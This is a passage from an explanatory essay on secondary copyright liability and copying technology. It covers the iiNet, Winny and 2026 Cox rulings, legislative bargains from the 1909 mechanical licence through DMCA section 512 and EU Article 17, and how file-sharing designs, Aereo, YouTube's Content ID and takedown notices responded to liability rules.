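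### An internet provider in Australia and a programmer in Japan

In Australia, 34 film and television companies tried to extend *Moorhouse* from photocopiers to internet connections. Their representatives sent the internet provider iiNet lists of its customers' internet addresses from which someone had shared films using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that iiNet had no part in running. iiNet did not warn, suspend or disconnect the customers. In *Roadshow Films v iiNet* (2012), the High Court of Australia unanimously held that iiNet had not authorised the customers' infringement.

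By then the Australian statute required judges to consider the defendant's power to prevent the infringement, its relationship with the infringer and whether it had taken reasonable steps. iiNet had much less power than the university in Moorhouse, because it could not remove a film from a customer's computer or from the BitTorrent network. It could only end the customer's contract, which would also have cut off his email and online banking, and he could then have signed up with another provider. The judges also thought iiNet could not safely disconnect people based on the film companies' notices, which gave too little information about how the companies had gathered their evidence.

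Japan dealt with file-sharing software through criminal law. In 2002 Isamu Kaneko, a research assistant at the University of Tokyo, released Winny, a free program that let people share files anonymously without a central server. Police arrested him in 2004, and in 2006 the Kyoto District Court convicted him of aiding two users' copyright infringement and fined him 1.5 million yen. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009, reasoning that someone who publishes such software is guilty only if he encourages people to use it solely or mainly to infringe.

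In December 2011 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the acquittal but considered the Osaka court's test too lenient. It held that a programmer can be guilty without encouraging infringement if he knows and accepts that more than an exceptional few of his users are likely to infringe. Winny met the factual part of this test, since about 40% of the files on its network appeared to be infringing. But Kaneko had repeatedly told people not to use it illegally, and the majority, with one justice dissenting, was not convinced that he had known and accepted how widely they would infringe.

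Under the Japanese test, courts consider how people actually use a product, as Blackmun would have done, but also what its author expected. This gives programmers a reason to warn users and perhaps a reason not to study what they do. Kaneko won, but the prosecution lasted more than seven years, which might be enough to deter another programmer.

### Cox and the billion-dollar verdict

Cox Communications, an American internet provider with about six million subscribers, was in a similar position to iiNet but had received far more complaints. The record companies hired the firm MarkMonitor to find the internet addresses of people sharing their songs. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years.

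Cox responded to infringement notices in stages. It warned a subscriber after the second notice, suspended service after later notices until the subscriber responded or called in, and could close the account after 13. Cox claimed that its warnings and suspensions ended 98% of the identified infringement. The record companies pointed out that it had closed only 32 accounts for infringement while closing hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills, and they cited employees who preferred to keep the revenue.

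In 2019, a Virginia jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 for each infringement (Stohr, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). Cox could not use the statutory safe harbour because an appeals court had already ruled that it lacked a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, threw out the vicarious liability finding and the damages. Cox did not profit directly from infringement, because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. But the court upheld contributory liability, reasoning that supplying a product while knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe is culpable enough.

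On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling, and no justice would have upheld the verdict. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider must have intended people to use its service to infringe, and that only inducement or a service tailored to infringement can prove this intent. Cox had discouraged infringement, at least officially, and an internet connection has many lawful uses.

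Thomas based this limit on the Court's precedents. In the 1911 *Ben Hur* case, the Court had said that a seller's indifferent knowledge of a buyer's unlawful plans was not enough for liability. Sony was not liable just because it knew some customers would infringe, and in the *Grokster* footnote the Court rejected liability for merely failing to prevent infringement. Thomas added that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's wrong, it usually says so expressly, so the Court was "loath to expand" copyright's judge-made exceptions.

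Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought Thomas had misread those precedents. The Court had said in *Grokster* that the staple article rule was never meant to displace fault-based liability derived from the common law, and she would have kept aiding and abetting as another ground for liability. The American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA) had also wanted to keep the older material contribution test, according to its *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

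Cox would still have won under her approach, because it could not tell from the notices which person behind a shared connection had infringed. Some of its customers were regional internet providers with thousands of users. She drew on a 2025 decision in which the Court refused to hold gun manufacturers liable for sales to Mexican drug cartels, partly because Mexico had not shown that the manufacturers knew which dealers supplied the cartels. Under her test, a service that could identify the infringing user and kept helping him would face a much greater risk of liability than Cox did.

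### What Cox ended and what it left

Napster lost on contributory infringement because it knew of particular files and left them available. The decision removed that ground for liability, and it also seems to leave no room for Posner's cost test. A company is not a contributory infringer merely because it fails to prevent infringement that it could cheaply prevent, although its inaction can still support other evidence of a bad purpose.

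Inducement is still a ground for liability, and Aimster would probably still lose because its tutorial taught people to copy protected songs. Napster might lose on the same ground because it promoted its site with screenshots listing infringing files.

The meaning of a "tailored" service is less certain. Thomas defined it as one that is not capable of substantial lawful use, but he also wrote that Cox had not tailored its service to make infringement easier, which could mean something broader. He did not settle whether a product is protected if it has lawful uses but hardly anyone uses it that way, a point Ginsburg and Breyer had disagreed on. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* warns that this simple rule may be complex to apply.

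Vicarious liability survives too, because the Court reviewed only the contributory claim. It had declined to hear the record companies' appeal on the vicarious claim, which leaves the Fourth Circuit's decision on that claim standing without endorsing it. The Ninth Circuit found the financial interest that vicarious liability requires in Napster, a free service, because infringing music attracted users who would be worth money later. The Fourth Circuit did not find it in Cox, even though Cox charged a monthly fee. A service that people join mainly for its infringing material is therefore much more exposed to vicarious liability than one they would pay for anyway.

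Vicarious liability is now the main rule of secondary copyright liability that gives companies that never encourage infringement a reason to police their users. Because it applies only to companies that can supervise their users, companies still have a reason to design products that leave them unable to do so.

Direct liability was not at issue in Cox. Copyright owners who can no longer rely on a service's knowledge of infringement have more reason to argue that the service made the copy itself, which was the question in Cablevision.

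### The criticism over the safe harbour

Sotomayor argued that the majority had made the 1998 safe harbour useless to internet providers, because a provider that isn't liable for serving known infringers doesn't need protection from that liability. Under the new rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who says a more scrupulous company has just cut him off for piracy. Cox's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the safe harbour would do nothing in future.

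Thomas replied that the safe harbour only creates a defence. The statute does not make anyone liable for serving known infringers, and it expressly provides that failing to meet the conditions must not count against a provider that argues it did nothing wrong. Sotomayor's own account of the history partly supports him. She acknowledged that Congress passed the law without knowing how far secondary liability extended, and a legislature may well offer protection against a liability that turns out not to exist. The safe harbour also still has some use for other online services, since a Senate report that Beezer quoted in the Napster case describes it as protection from direct and vicarious claims as well as contributory ones.

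The reply is more convincing about the law than about providers' incentives. Sotomayor was right that an ordinary internet provider now has little legal reason to act on a notice, since its flat fees make vicarious liability unlikely and it does not make the copies. How much is lost depends on how well the threat of liability worked before. Cox built its warning system under that threat, but it closed only 32 accounts and still failed to qualify for the safe harbour. Other providers may have taken the safe harbour's conditions more seriously.

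The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could investigate whether providers stop complying. If they do, Congress could make some of the conditions mandatory or write a standard for secondary liability into the Copyright Act, as it did for patents.

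## What bargains did legislatures strike over copying devices and services?

Legislatures have often answered court rulings on copying technology with a bargain. The toolmaker takes on some duty, and copyright owners give up some of their power to sue or to refuse permission. The bargains in the table differ mainly in what the toolmaker must do. The gap is roughly the number of years between when the public took up the technology and when the law passed.

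| Type | Law | Gap | Toolmaker's duty | Main losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | US Copyright Act, 1909 | 10 years | Pay 2 cents a copy | A company that had bought exclusive rights |
| Levy | German Copyright Act, 1965 | 15 years | Pay up to 5% of the factory price | Buyers who never taped music |
| Mandated technology | US Audio Home Recording Act, 1992 | 5 years | Fit a copy-limiting system and pay 2% | Makers and buyers of digital recorders |
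| Conditional immunity | US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, section 512, 1998 | 5 years | Act on complaints | Owners whose works keep reappearing |
| Ban on tools | Same Act, section 1201, 1998 | 2 years, from the first DVD players | Sell nothing that breaks copy locks | People with a lawful reason to break one |
| Best-efforts duty | EU copyright directive, Article 17, 2019 | 14 years | Seek licences and block identified works | Large platforms and some of their users |

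### The piano roll and the two-cent licence

A piano roll is a strip of perforated paper that makes a mechanical piano play a tune. By 1900 many American homes had player pianos or phonographs, and the companies that made the rolls and records could use a composer's music without paying him. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed this in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908). It held that a copy of a tune had to be written or printed in notation that people could read, which a roll was not. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed with the result but thought anything that mechanically reproduces the sounds ought to count as a copy. The roll makers did the copying themselves, so the dispute was about direct liability, which Sony never faced.

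Congress had been working on the problem since 1906. Harry Henn, a law professor at Cornell, traced the bills in a study printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). At the hearings, the composers John Philip Sousa and Victor Herbert complained that manufacturers used their work without paying. John O'Connell, who represented the piano makers, replied that his clients would pay if every manufacturer could use the music on the same terms. They feared the Aeolian Company, which had signed exclusive contracts of at least 35 years with more than 80 leading music publishers. In return, Aeolian had promised to take the *White-Smith* case to the Supreme Court. If composers gained control over rolls, Aeolian might end up with most of the music. The treasurer of the White-Smith company thought Aeolian's rivals had greatly exaggerated the danger.

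After hearings in March 1908, Senator Reed Smoot asked the interested groups to settle the matter among themselves. Songwriters, piano makers and phonograph companies accepted a single royalty for everybody, although the phonograph companies thought two cents was too much for cheap records. Some music publishers objected and delayed the bill for a session. It became law in March 1909.

The owner of a new song could now refuse to let anyone record it. But once he allowed one recording, any other manufacturer could make its own by paying him two cents per roll or record. A song that sold 100,000 records, as composers believed the biggest hits did, would bring in $2,000.

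Aeolian lost most of the value of its contracts. Composers gained an income but got nothing for songs published before July 1909, and after the first recording they could not insist on more than two cents. When Congress chose that rate, it considered it equal to about 5% of the manufacturer's price, and it left the rate at two cents until 1978.

### The tape recorder and the levy

A royalty on each copy was practical for rolls and records because a few factories made them. Germans with tape recorders made their own copies at home, where nobody could count them. In a chapter of Sherman and Wiseman's *Copyright and the Challenge of the New* (2012), the Dutch copyright scholar P. Bernt Hugenholtz describes how Germany dealt with this problem.

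Recorders reached German shops in the early 1950s. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for composers, proposed in 1950 that every owner of a recorder should pay it a regular fee. Two manufacturers, AEG and Loewe Opta, agreed instead to pay GEMA 1% of the production value of each machine. Grundig and others refused, arguing that what customers did at home was the customers' business. GEMA sued four of the companies that refused in 1952.

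German law allowed copying for personal use, but in 1955 the Federal Supreme Court held that this exception did not cover home taping, because the legislators who wrote it in 1901 had in mind poor musicians copying sheet music by hand. The court thought that authors had a natural right to payment whenever people enjoyed their work, at home or in public. It held Grundig responsible because its recorder was suited to infringement, had input buttons marked for radio and record player, and came with advertising that promoted such uses. Grundig answered that people could also use the machine for dictation, but the court still held it responsible. Justice Stevens gave lawful uses far more weight 29 years later, when he wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in favor of Sony. The German remedy was mild, though, and let Grundig go on selling recorders if it included a notice warning buyers not to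 infringe.

The notices had very little effect. By the mid-1960s people had bought about three million recorders, but only about 5,000 owners had taken out a licence from GEMA. GEMA then asked the court to make manufacturers collect buyers' names. The court refused in 1964 because of the constitutional protection of the home, and commentators compared the idea to the methods of a police state. The court suggested that GEMA might instead ask manufacturers for a single payment on each machine.

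The German parliament adopted that suggestion in September 1965. A government draft had proposed charging the owners of recorders directly, but a parliamentary committee doubted that anyone could enforce this. Under the final law, people could tape at home, and manufacturers and importers paid an agency run by the rights holders. The two sides negotiated the amount, which could not exceed 5% of the factory price. The levy raised about 4 million marks in its first year and six times as much by 1978.

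The committee expected manufacturers to pass the levy on to buyers, so members of Germany's "sound hunter" clubs, who recorded birdsong and engine noise, paid as much as anyone else. The committee thought that any recorder would probably be used to tape music at some point. That is probably true of most machines, but it doesn't show much about how much each owner copied. The levy also gave Grundig no reason to build a recorder that blocked copying, since the charge would have been the same.

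Other European countries began copying the German model around 1980. The British government endorsed a levy in 1986 but dropped it after tape manufacturers and consumer groups objected. A 2001 EU directive (text on EUR-Lex) lets a country permit private copying only if rights holders receive "fair compensation", which must take account of any technological locks on the works. Hugenholtz points out that this changed the reason for paying. The German judges thought authors deserved a reward for every use, whereas fair compensation makes up for harm.

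Levies still raised €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, most of it in Europe, according to CISAC's *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying* (2026). CISAC, a confederation of collecting societies, wants more countries to adopt levies. Its *Private Copying Global Study 2026* counts 31 European countries with levies and estimates the cost at €1 to €3 per person a year. Revenue has been flat since 2017, so inflation has reduced its value.

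Streaming may further reduce the role of levies. Dutch collecting societies wanted the computer makers HP and Dell to pay a levy for songs and films that streaming subscribers save for offline use. *Streaming Without Copying* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) explains why the EU Court of Justice rejected this in April 2026. The streaming company places the file on the device, encrypts it and can delete it when the subscription ends, and the copyright owner has already licensed the copy, so the subscriber never has a private copy. On this reasoning, a levy compensates owners only for copies they cannot control. The blog suggests that existing levies on television set-top boxes may be open to the same objection.

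### Digital tape and the mandatory copy limit

In the United States, the Betamax decision had dealt with television, and lawyers still disagreed about whether taping music at home was lawful. Digital audio tape made the question urgent in 1987. Each generation of ordinary cassette copies sounds worse than the last, but a digital copy loses almost nothing, so one tape could be the source of thousands of good copies.

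Record companies first wanted a law requiring recorders to contain Copycode, a system from CBS Records that removed a small part of the sound so that machines would refuse to copy the music. The House Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (1992) reports that in government tests Copycode harmed the sound, sometimes failed to stop copying and was easy to get round. The industry replaced it with the Serial Copy Management System, under which a recorder marks each digital copy it makes and refuses to copy anything with that mark. The owner of a disc could make any number of copies from the disc itself, but nobody could make digital copies of those copies.

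In July 1989 record companies and electronics manufacturers announced in Athens that they would ask legislatures to make the system compulsory. Their talks had excluded songwriters and music publishers, who opposed the resulting bill in Congress because it contained no royalty. In July 1990 these opponents sued Sony for contributory infringement. They joined a second round of talks, and all the groups reached agreement in June 1991. Congress cut the bill from 57 pages to 28 and passed it in October 1992.

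The U.S. *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* requires every digital audio recorder sold to consumers to contain the serial-copy system or an equivalent. The manufacturer or importer also pays 2% of its selling price on each recorder, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8, and 3% on blank digital tapes and discs. Two thirds of the money goes to record companies and performers, and one third to songwriters and publishers.

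In exchange, section 1008 bars copyright suits over making or selling audio recorders and over consumers' noncommercial taping of music. It also covers analogue equipment, so the makers of ordinary cassette decks gained immunity without paying anything. The record companies gave up a claim that would have been hard to enforce. The cost fell on digital recorders, and digital tape never sold well to the public.

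The serial-copy rule put a safeguard into every machine it covered, which neither the levy nor the staple article rule could do. Its weakness was how it defined those machines. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a cassette-sized player that held about an hour of music transferred from a computer. The Rio had no serial-copy system and Diamond paid no royalty, so the record companies sued.

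In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that the Audio Home Recording Act did not cover the Rio, a portable MP3 player. A recorder fell under the Act only if it copied from a "digital musical recording", meaning an object that holds sounds and very little else. The Rio copied from a computer's hard drive, which also holds programs. The computer was outside the Act too, because people do not buy computers primarily to copy music. The trial judge had worried that anyone could now escape the rules by passing music through a computer. Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain conceded that this might be so, but wrote that "the Act seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". The Act's system for preventing serial copying would have had no effect in a Rio anyway, since MP3 files generally carried no marks for it to read.

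Another court later applied the same reading to car stereos that copy CDs onto a hard drive, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in Love with My Car and the Digital Audio Recording Device*. The reading also limits the immunity. When Napster argued in 2001 that section 1008 protected its users, the Ninth Circuit answered that the Act did not cover copying to a computer. After five years of negotiation, the Act set rules for a machine that few people bought and left out computers, which most people would soon use to copy music.

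### Immunity with conditions

Major copyright owners and internet companies negotiated the terms of Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act under Senate supervision in 1998. The section created the safe harbour that Cox failed to qualify for, and Congress required neither a chip nor a fee from internet companies.

The conditions depend on the service. A site that hosts users' uploads has to do roughly the following.

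1. It registers an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints.
2. It adopts a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances, tells its users and carries the policy out. It must also leave alone any standard technical measures that owners use to identify or protect their works.
3. If it learns of infringing material, or of facts that make the infringement obvious, it removes the material quickly.
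4. It does not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
5. When a copyright owner sends a proper complaint identifying the work and where it is, the site takes the material down quickly.

The site also tells the uploader about the removal, to protect itself against claims from him. He can object under penalty of perjury. If the copyright owner doesn't then sue, the site puts the material back 10 to 14 working days after the objection. Anyone who knowingly lies in a complaint or an objection is liable for the damage the lie causes.

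For an internet provider such as Cox, the repeat-infringer policy matters most, because the provider does not host the files its customers share and has nothing to take down. No service has to search for infringement to keep its protection. The fourth condition closely resembles vicarious liability, and a strict reading would deny protection to every host, because any host that obeys complaints can remove files. Appeals courts have therefore required more than the ability to delete files.

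Section 512 gives a site a strong reason to respond to complaints and almost none to prevent infringement before anyone complains. YouTube built a filter even though the statute did not require one.

In May 2020 the U.S. Copyright Office published what Venable's *DMCA 512 Report* (2020) describes as the first comprehensive government study of Section 512 of the DMCA. The Office concluded that the system is "unbalanced" (*Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 512*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Copyright Office Says Courts Have Construed DMCA Too Favorably for Online Providers* (2020) explains that the Office thought courts had read the law far more favourably to online companies than Congress intended. The Office asked Congress for clarifications rather than wholesale change.

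Online companies had told the US Copyright Office that section 512 let them grow without ruinous lawsuits. Authors Alliance's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Section 512* (2020) describes complaints from copyright owners that material reappeared as soon as a site removed it, and from user groups that sites took down lawful material by mistake.

The Office argued, in part, that one of the two main groups was almost uniformly unhappy, which suggested the law was missing some of its aims. Techdirt's *Does The US Copyright Office Not Know That Copyright Policy's Main Stakeholders* (2020) objected that this argument left the public out of the balance. Unhappiness is also weak evidence, since any party to a compromise has reason to ask for better terms. The reappearing files are a more serious problem, because a complaint removes one copy at one address and nothing in the conditions stops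 another user from uploading the same film an hour later.

### The European version

The EU gave hosting companies similar protection in 2000. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive withdrew much of that protection from businesses that organise and promote large amounts of work uploaded by their users. The article doesn't cover online marketplaces, private cloud storage or non-profit online encyclopaedias.

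Article 17 treats the platform as communicating the uploaded works to the public itself, so the platform needs the owners' permission. Without it, the platform is liable unless it meets three conditions. It must have made its best efforts to get a licence. It must have made its best efforts, by high professional standards, to keep out works that owners have identified to it. And after a complaint it must take the work down quickly and try to stop it from coming back. A service less than three years old with a turnover under €10 million has a lighter duty.

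An American host can wait for complaints, while a European platform has to show what it did beforehand, much as Posner would have required of Aimster. The European platform must also prevent re-uploads, the problem that American copyright owners described to the Copyright Office.

The platforms never agreed to this bargain. The European Commission proposed it in 2016, after record companies had complained for years that YouTube paid them too little. YouTube campaigned against it, but the European Parliament approved the directive by 348 votes to 274 in March 2019.

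Article 17 also gave users reason to worry. It says that platforms must not block parody, quotation or other lawful uses, and that it creates no general duty to monitor, but a platform can hardly keep out identified works without checking what people upload. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duty for that reason. In 2022 the court upheld it on condition that platforms' filters can adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones. The accuracy required is still a matter of judgment.

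### The ban on tools for breaking locks

Section 1201 of the 1998 American law also protects the locks that copyright owners put on their works. It forbids bypassing a lock that controls access to a work, and making or selling tools for bypassing locks on access or copying. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily to break such locks, if it has only limited other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for breaking them.

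This reverses the staple article rule for one class of products. A program whose main purpose is to unlock DVDs is illegal even if half its users only want to watch their own discs on an unsupported computer. In 2000 a federal judge in New York barred a magazine from distributing one such program, DeCSS, and held that the Betamax decision was no defence.

Film and music companies wanted the ban on bypassing digital locks, which a 1996 treaty already obliged the United States to protect. Libraries and teachers won a review every three years, in which the Librarian of Congress can let people bypass access locks for particular purposes. Those exemptions do not let anyone sell the tools, so a teacher with permission to unlock a film may find no one to buy them from.

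Electronics manufacturers won a clause saying that they need not design products to respond to any particular lock. Congress made an exception for video recorders, requiring new analogue machines from 2000 to respond to a signal that spoils recordings. Studios could put the signal on films they sold on tape or showed by pay-per-view, but not on free broadcasts. Universal and Disney had asked for a modified recorder in 1976. Congress exempted Betamax machines from the rule until Americans bought 1,000 of them in a single year.

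## How did liability rules change the design of copying technology?

Congress required digital tape recorders to include a chip that blocked copies of copies. It set no such requirement for file-sharing programs or video sites, but liability changed their designs too. Programmers and their lawyers studied why the last defendant had lost and tried to design products that avoided the same grounds for liability.

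### File-sharing without an index

A file-sharing network has to connect users, find the songs they want and transfer them. Napster's users transferred songs between their own computers, but Napster ran the searches on its servers. This worked well because Napster could add servers as more people joined, and at its height it had tens of millions of users. But Napster could also block anyone who offered infringing songs, and Wu (2003) argues in *When Code Isn't Law* that this ability doomed the company in court.

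Justin Frankel and Tom Pepper, programmers at a subsidiary of AOL, wrote Gnutella, a replacement for Napster, in two weeks. According to Giblin's *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities* (2012), they wanted Napster's results without the parts that attracted liability. AOL, which was about to merge with the media company Time Warner, soon withdrew the program, but thousands of people already had it and volunteers kept it going. On Gnutella every computer did the same job. A search went from one user's computer to a few others, which looked through their own shared folders and passed the request on. No company ran the network, so nobody could block a user and a judge had no central server to shut down. By 2003 Wu knew of no one who had sued a developer for working on Gnutella.

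Frankel and Pepper released Gnutella in March 2000, three months after the record companies sued Napster and four months before a judge ruled against it. The threat of liability was apparently enough to change how copying technology was designed.

The new design worked less well. When the judge ordered Napster to stop in July 2000, thousands of its users tried to move to Gnutella, which crashed and stayed unusable for more than a month. Each search used capacity on every computer it passed through, and many of those computers had slow modems. Nobody could make users contribute. Researchers at Xerox found that almost 70% of them shared no files, and 1% of the computers sharing files supplied nearly half of all search responses.

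Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis's FastTrack system, on which Kazaa and Grokster ran, was only partly centralized. A central server registered users and helped them find each other, but the system had the computers of users with fast connections do the work of Napster's servers, without telling those users. Kazaa could not shut the network down. FastTrack had two to four million users online at a time, and people downloaded Kazaa alone an estimated 317 million times in less than four years. The companies also moved some of their operations to places American courts could not easily reach. Kazaa's parent company registered in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law, and Grokster kept its servers on the Caribbean island of Nevis.

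Policing users at all had become a legal risk. BearShare and LimeWire, two later Gnutella programs, refused requests from people who shared no files. Wu warned that this might make the programs' developers easier to sue, because it suggested they had some control over the network.

After the *Grokster* decision in 2005, developers had more reason to watch what they said than to change their software. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker, Wu called this the "Miss Manners rule", under which a company must not show an unseemly interest in infringement.

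Copyright owners won every major case against the file-sharing companies, and Napster, Aimster, Grokster, Morpheus and Kazaa all effectively left the market. Yet by 2007 more file-sharing programs were available than ever. SourceForge, a website for open-source software, listed 2,180 file-sharing projects in October 2007 and 3,502 in December 2008. Giblin attributes this growth to courts treating software like a physical product. Judges had assumed that mass-copying technology is expensive to make and that its makers want a profit, so suing one company would deter others. Those assumptions don't hold for volunteers who give away their code.

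Her figures start two years after the *Grokster* decision and come from a single website. They show that the lawsuits did not stop development, but they do not show that the decision sped it up. The lawsuits did shift development from companies, which a court could order to install a filter, to scattered volunteers.

### One antenna for each viewer

Cablevision won its copyright case in 2008 partly because its remote recorder kept a separate copy for each customer and sent it only to that customer. If 10,000 customers recorded the same film, it kept 10,000 identical copies, although one would have been technically sufficient.

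Aereo applied the same idea to live television. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a central warehouse. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, available on WIPO Lex, when a subscriber chose a programme, a server assigned him an antenna that nobody else could use during the show and tuned it to the right channel. Other equipment converted the signal for the internet, and a server saved the data in a folder reserved for him and streamed it to him a few seconds behind the broadcast. Two people watching the same programme therefore used two antennas and two copies. Aereo argued that it was only renting out equipment, and it paid the broadcasters nothing.

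The broadcasters sued in March 2012. Two lower courts followed the Cablevision ruling and refused to stop the service. Denny Chin, a dissenting appeals judge, called Aereo's system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance", after the cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated machines. In June 2014 the Supreme Court sided with the broadcasters by six votes to three because Aereo closely resembled a cable company. The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc*, read the decision as a sign that the Court would look at commercial realities and not let companies use a new technical design to avoid the Copyright Act. Aereo suspended its service within days and filed for bankruptcy that November.

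Gnutella's developers had given up control over its users, and with it any easy way to charge them. Aereo, which wanted to keep its customers and their monthly fees, still ran all the equipment, and its duplicate antennas made no difference that a viewer would notice. The Court did not rule on services that people pay for mainly to store material remotely, so keeping a separate copy for each customer remained a sensible precaution for remote recorders and online storage.

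### Reasons not to look

A service could also avoid liability by limiting what its owner knew. Under the Napster ruling, an operator had to act only on specific infringing files it had learned about. Giblin thinks a strict application of that ruling would probably have cleared Aimster's creator, John Deep, because his software encrypted everything. Judge Posner prevented this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court defined wilful blindness more exactly, as believing that a fact is very likely true and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

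The largest test of this idea began in March 2007, when Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube for $1 billion over about 79,000 clips. YouTube removed clips when copyright owners complained. In February 2007 Viacom had sent a notice covering about 100,000 videos, and YouTube took down virtually all of them by the next business day. But Viacom argued that YouTube had known about the infringement all along.

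There is some evidence that liability rules influenced YouTube's design. In 2005 one of its founders suggested leaving a CNN clip up until CNN's lawyers wrote to complain. YouTube also briefly let users flag videos as copyrighted, then removed the option. Viacom's filings quoted a founder as reasoning that the site was better off if notice came from copyright owners rather than users. An internal estimate put copyrighted material at 75% to 80% of what people watched on the site.

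Judge Louis Stanton ruled for YouTube in 2010, holding that a site loses the safe harbour only if it knows of particular infringing items, not just of infringement in general. In 2012 the Second Circuit agreed on that point but sent the case back because a jury might find that the founders had known of particular clips. It also held that wilful blindness could count as knowledge, but that failing to look could not by itself be wilful blindness, because section 512 does not require a site to monitor its users. In 2013 Stanton ruled for YouTube again because Viacom could not show, clip by clip, what YouTube had known or had avoided learning. The companies settled in 2014.

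These rulings made deliberate ignorance hard to prove against a site with millions of videos. They also left sites with a reason not to have employees check uploads, since an employee who recognises an infringing film gives the site the knowledge that Viacom could not prove. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit held that the blogging site LiveJournal might lose its safe harbour because moderators had reviewed posts before publishing them. The *Cox* decision has reduced this risk, because knowledge alone no longer makes a service a contributory infringer. But a host that relies on the safe harbour must still act on what it knows.

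### YouTube's filter

YouTube launched its copyright filter, Content ID, in 2007. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) attributes the launch to Viacom's lawsuit and similar threats from record labels. Viacom later limited its claims to the period before YouTube adopted the filter, which gave other sites a good reason to build one.

A rights holder gives YouTube a reference file, such as a recording, and states in which countries he owns the rights. He also chooses whether to block matching videos, collect their advertising money, or only track how many people watch them. Software reduces the file to a digital fingerprint, a compact description of its sound or pictures, and compares that with every upload. For music, it looks first for the same recording. If it finds none, it looks for the same melody, which can catch a cover version. Uploaders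 try to avoid detection by mirroring the picture or changing the pitch of the sound.

Content ID made 2.5 billion claims in 2025, or 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which cites YouTube's latest transparency report. Only 4,454 rights holders used Content ID, while 295,531 filed requests through the ordinary web form. Rights holders chose to collect money in more than 90% of claims, and Content ID had paid out over $12 billion by the end of 2024. YouTube says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on copyright tools, of which Content ID is the most important.

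YouTube probably kept the filter after winning in court because of the money, since an infringing video becomes a licensed one that can carry advertising. YouTube is still adding to its detection tools. In December 2026, Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that the site can now identify AI-simulated singing voices.

Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of the Content ID claims made in 2025, but that was still 12.8 million disputes, and they won 67% of them. They may have disputed so few because the claims were accurate, or because most uploaders didn't think a dispute was worth the trouble. In a preliminary draft, Arnórsson and colleagues tested the system's accuracy by privately uploading thousands of blank videos with soundtracks whose legal status they knew. Content ID claimed only 55% of 4,000 copyrighted recordings, although it named the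 right work in 98% of those claims. It claimed about 94% of recordings from the three major labels and 57% of those from independent labels, whose owners often have no direct access to the system.

Content ID also claimed 45% of 790 classical recordings that nobody should have been able to claim under YouTube's rules. One claimant accounted for 81 of the 417 claims on those recordings, and its records attributed a piece by Haydn to Bartók. Old classical music is a hard test because many performances of a piece sound alike, so the error rate across all of YouTube is probably much lower. But many of the mistakes came from ownership information that YouTube had not checked, and better matching would not fix those mistakes.

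### Errors in takedown notices

Most sites waited for complaints, as section 512 allows, rather than building anything like Content ID. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined how well this works through interviews and two samples of notices. One sample contained about 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received over six months in 2013, mostly from automated systems. The other came from Google's image search, where individuals and small businesses sent more of the notices.

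About 28% of the requests in the web-search sample were questionable, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. Some were improperly formatted, and others complained about what might have been fair use. About one request in 25 pointed to material that plainly wasn't the work in question. Of the image-search notices, 72% were questionable. One woman had sent more than half of these notices, all of them faulty, but 36.8% of the rest were questionable too. Karaganis said the trouble with automation was that the number of notices made it nearly impossible for people to review them, rather than its error rate, since "Human senders turn out to be even worse on average".

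A blog post from Nova Southeastern University, *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, objected that the notices had gone mostly to Google, so the rates did not describe takedown notices in general. This is a fair criticism of the headlines. A search engine link also differs from a video that a site hosts, and a questionable notice may still point to an infringing copy. The interviews are better evidence of why lawful material disappears, because some services told Urban and colleagues that they complied with doubtful requests for fear of losing the safe harbour.

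Google Search handled more than five billion removal requests in 2025, up from 250,000 a year fifteen years earlier, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. By late November 2026, copyright owners had reported 21.3 billion web addresses. Van der Sar, in *Google’s Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, calculated that 54% of the addresses reported that month weren't in Google's search index. Such notices can still be useful, because Google can keep the addresses from ever appearing, but they show how easy it is to send one. On YouTube's web form, which anyone can use, reviewers thought that more than 6% of the removal requests in 2025 were probably false claims of ownership.

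### Why nobody agreed on a standard filter

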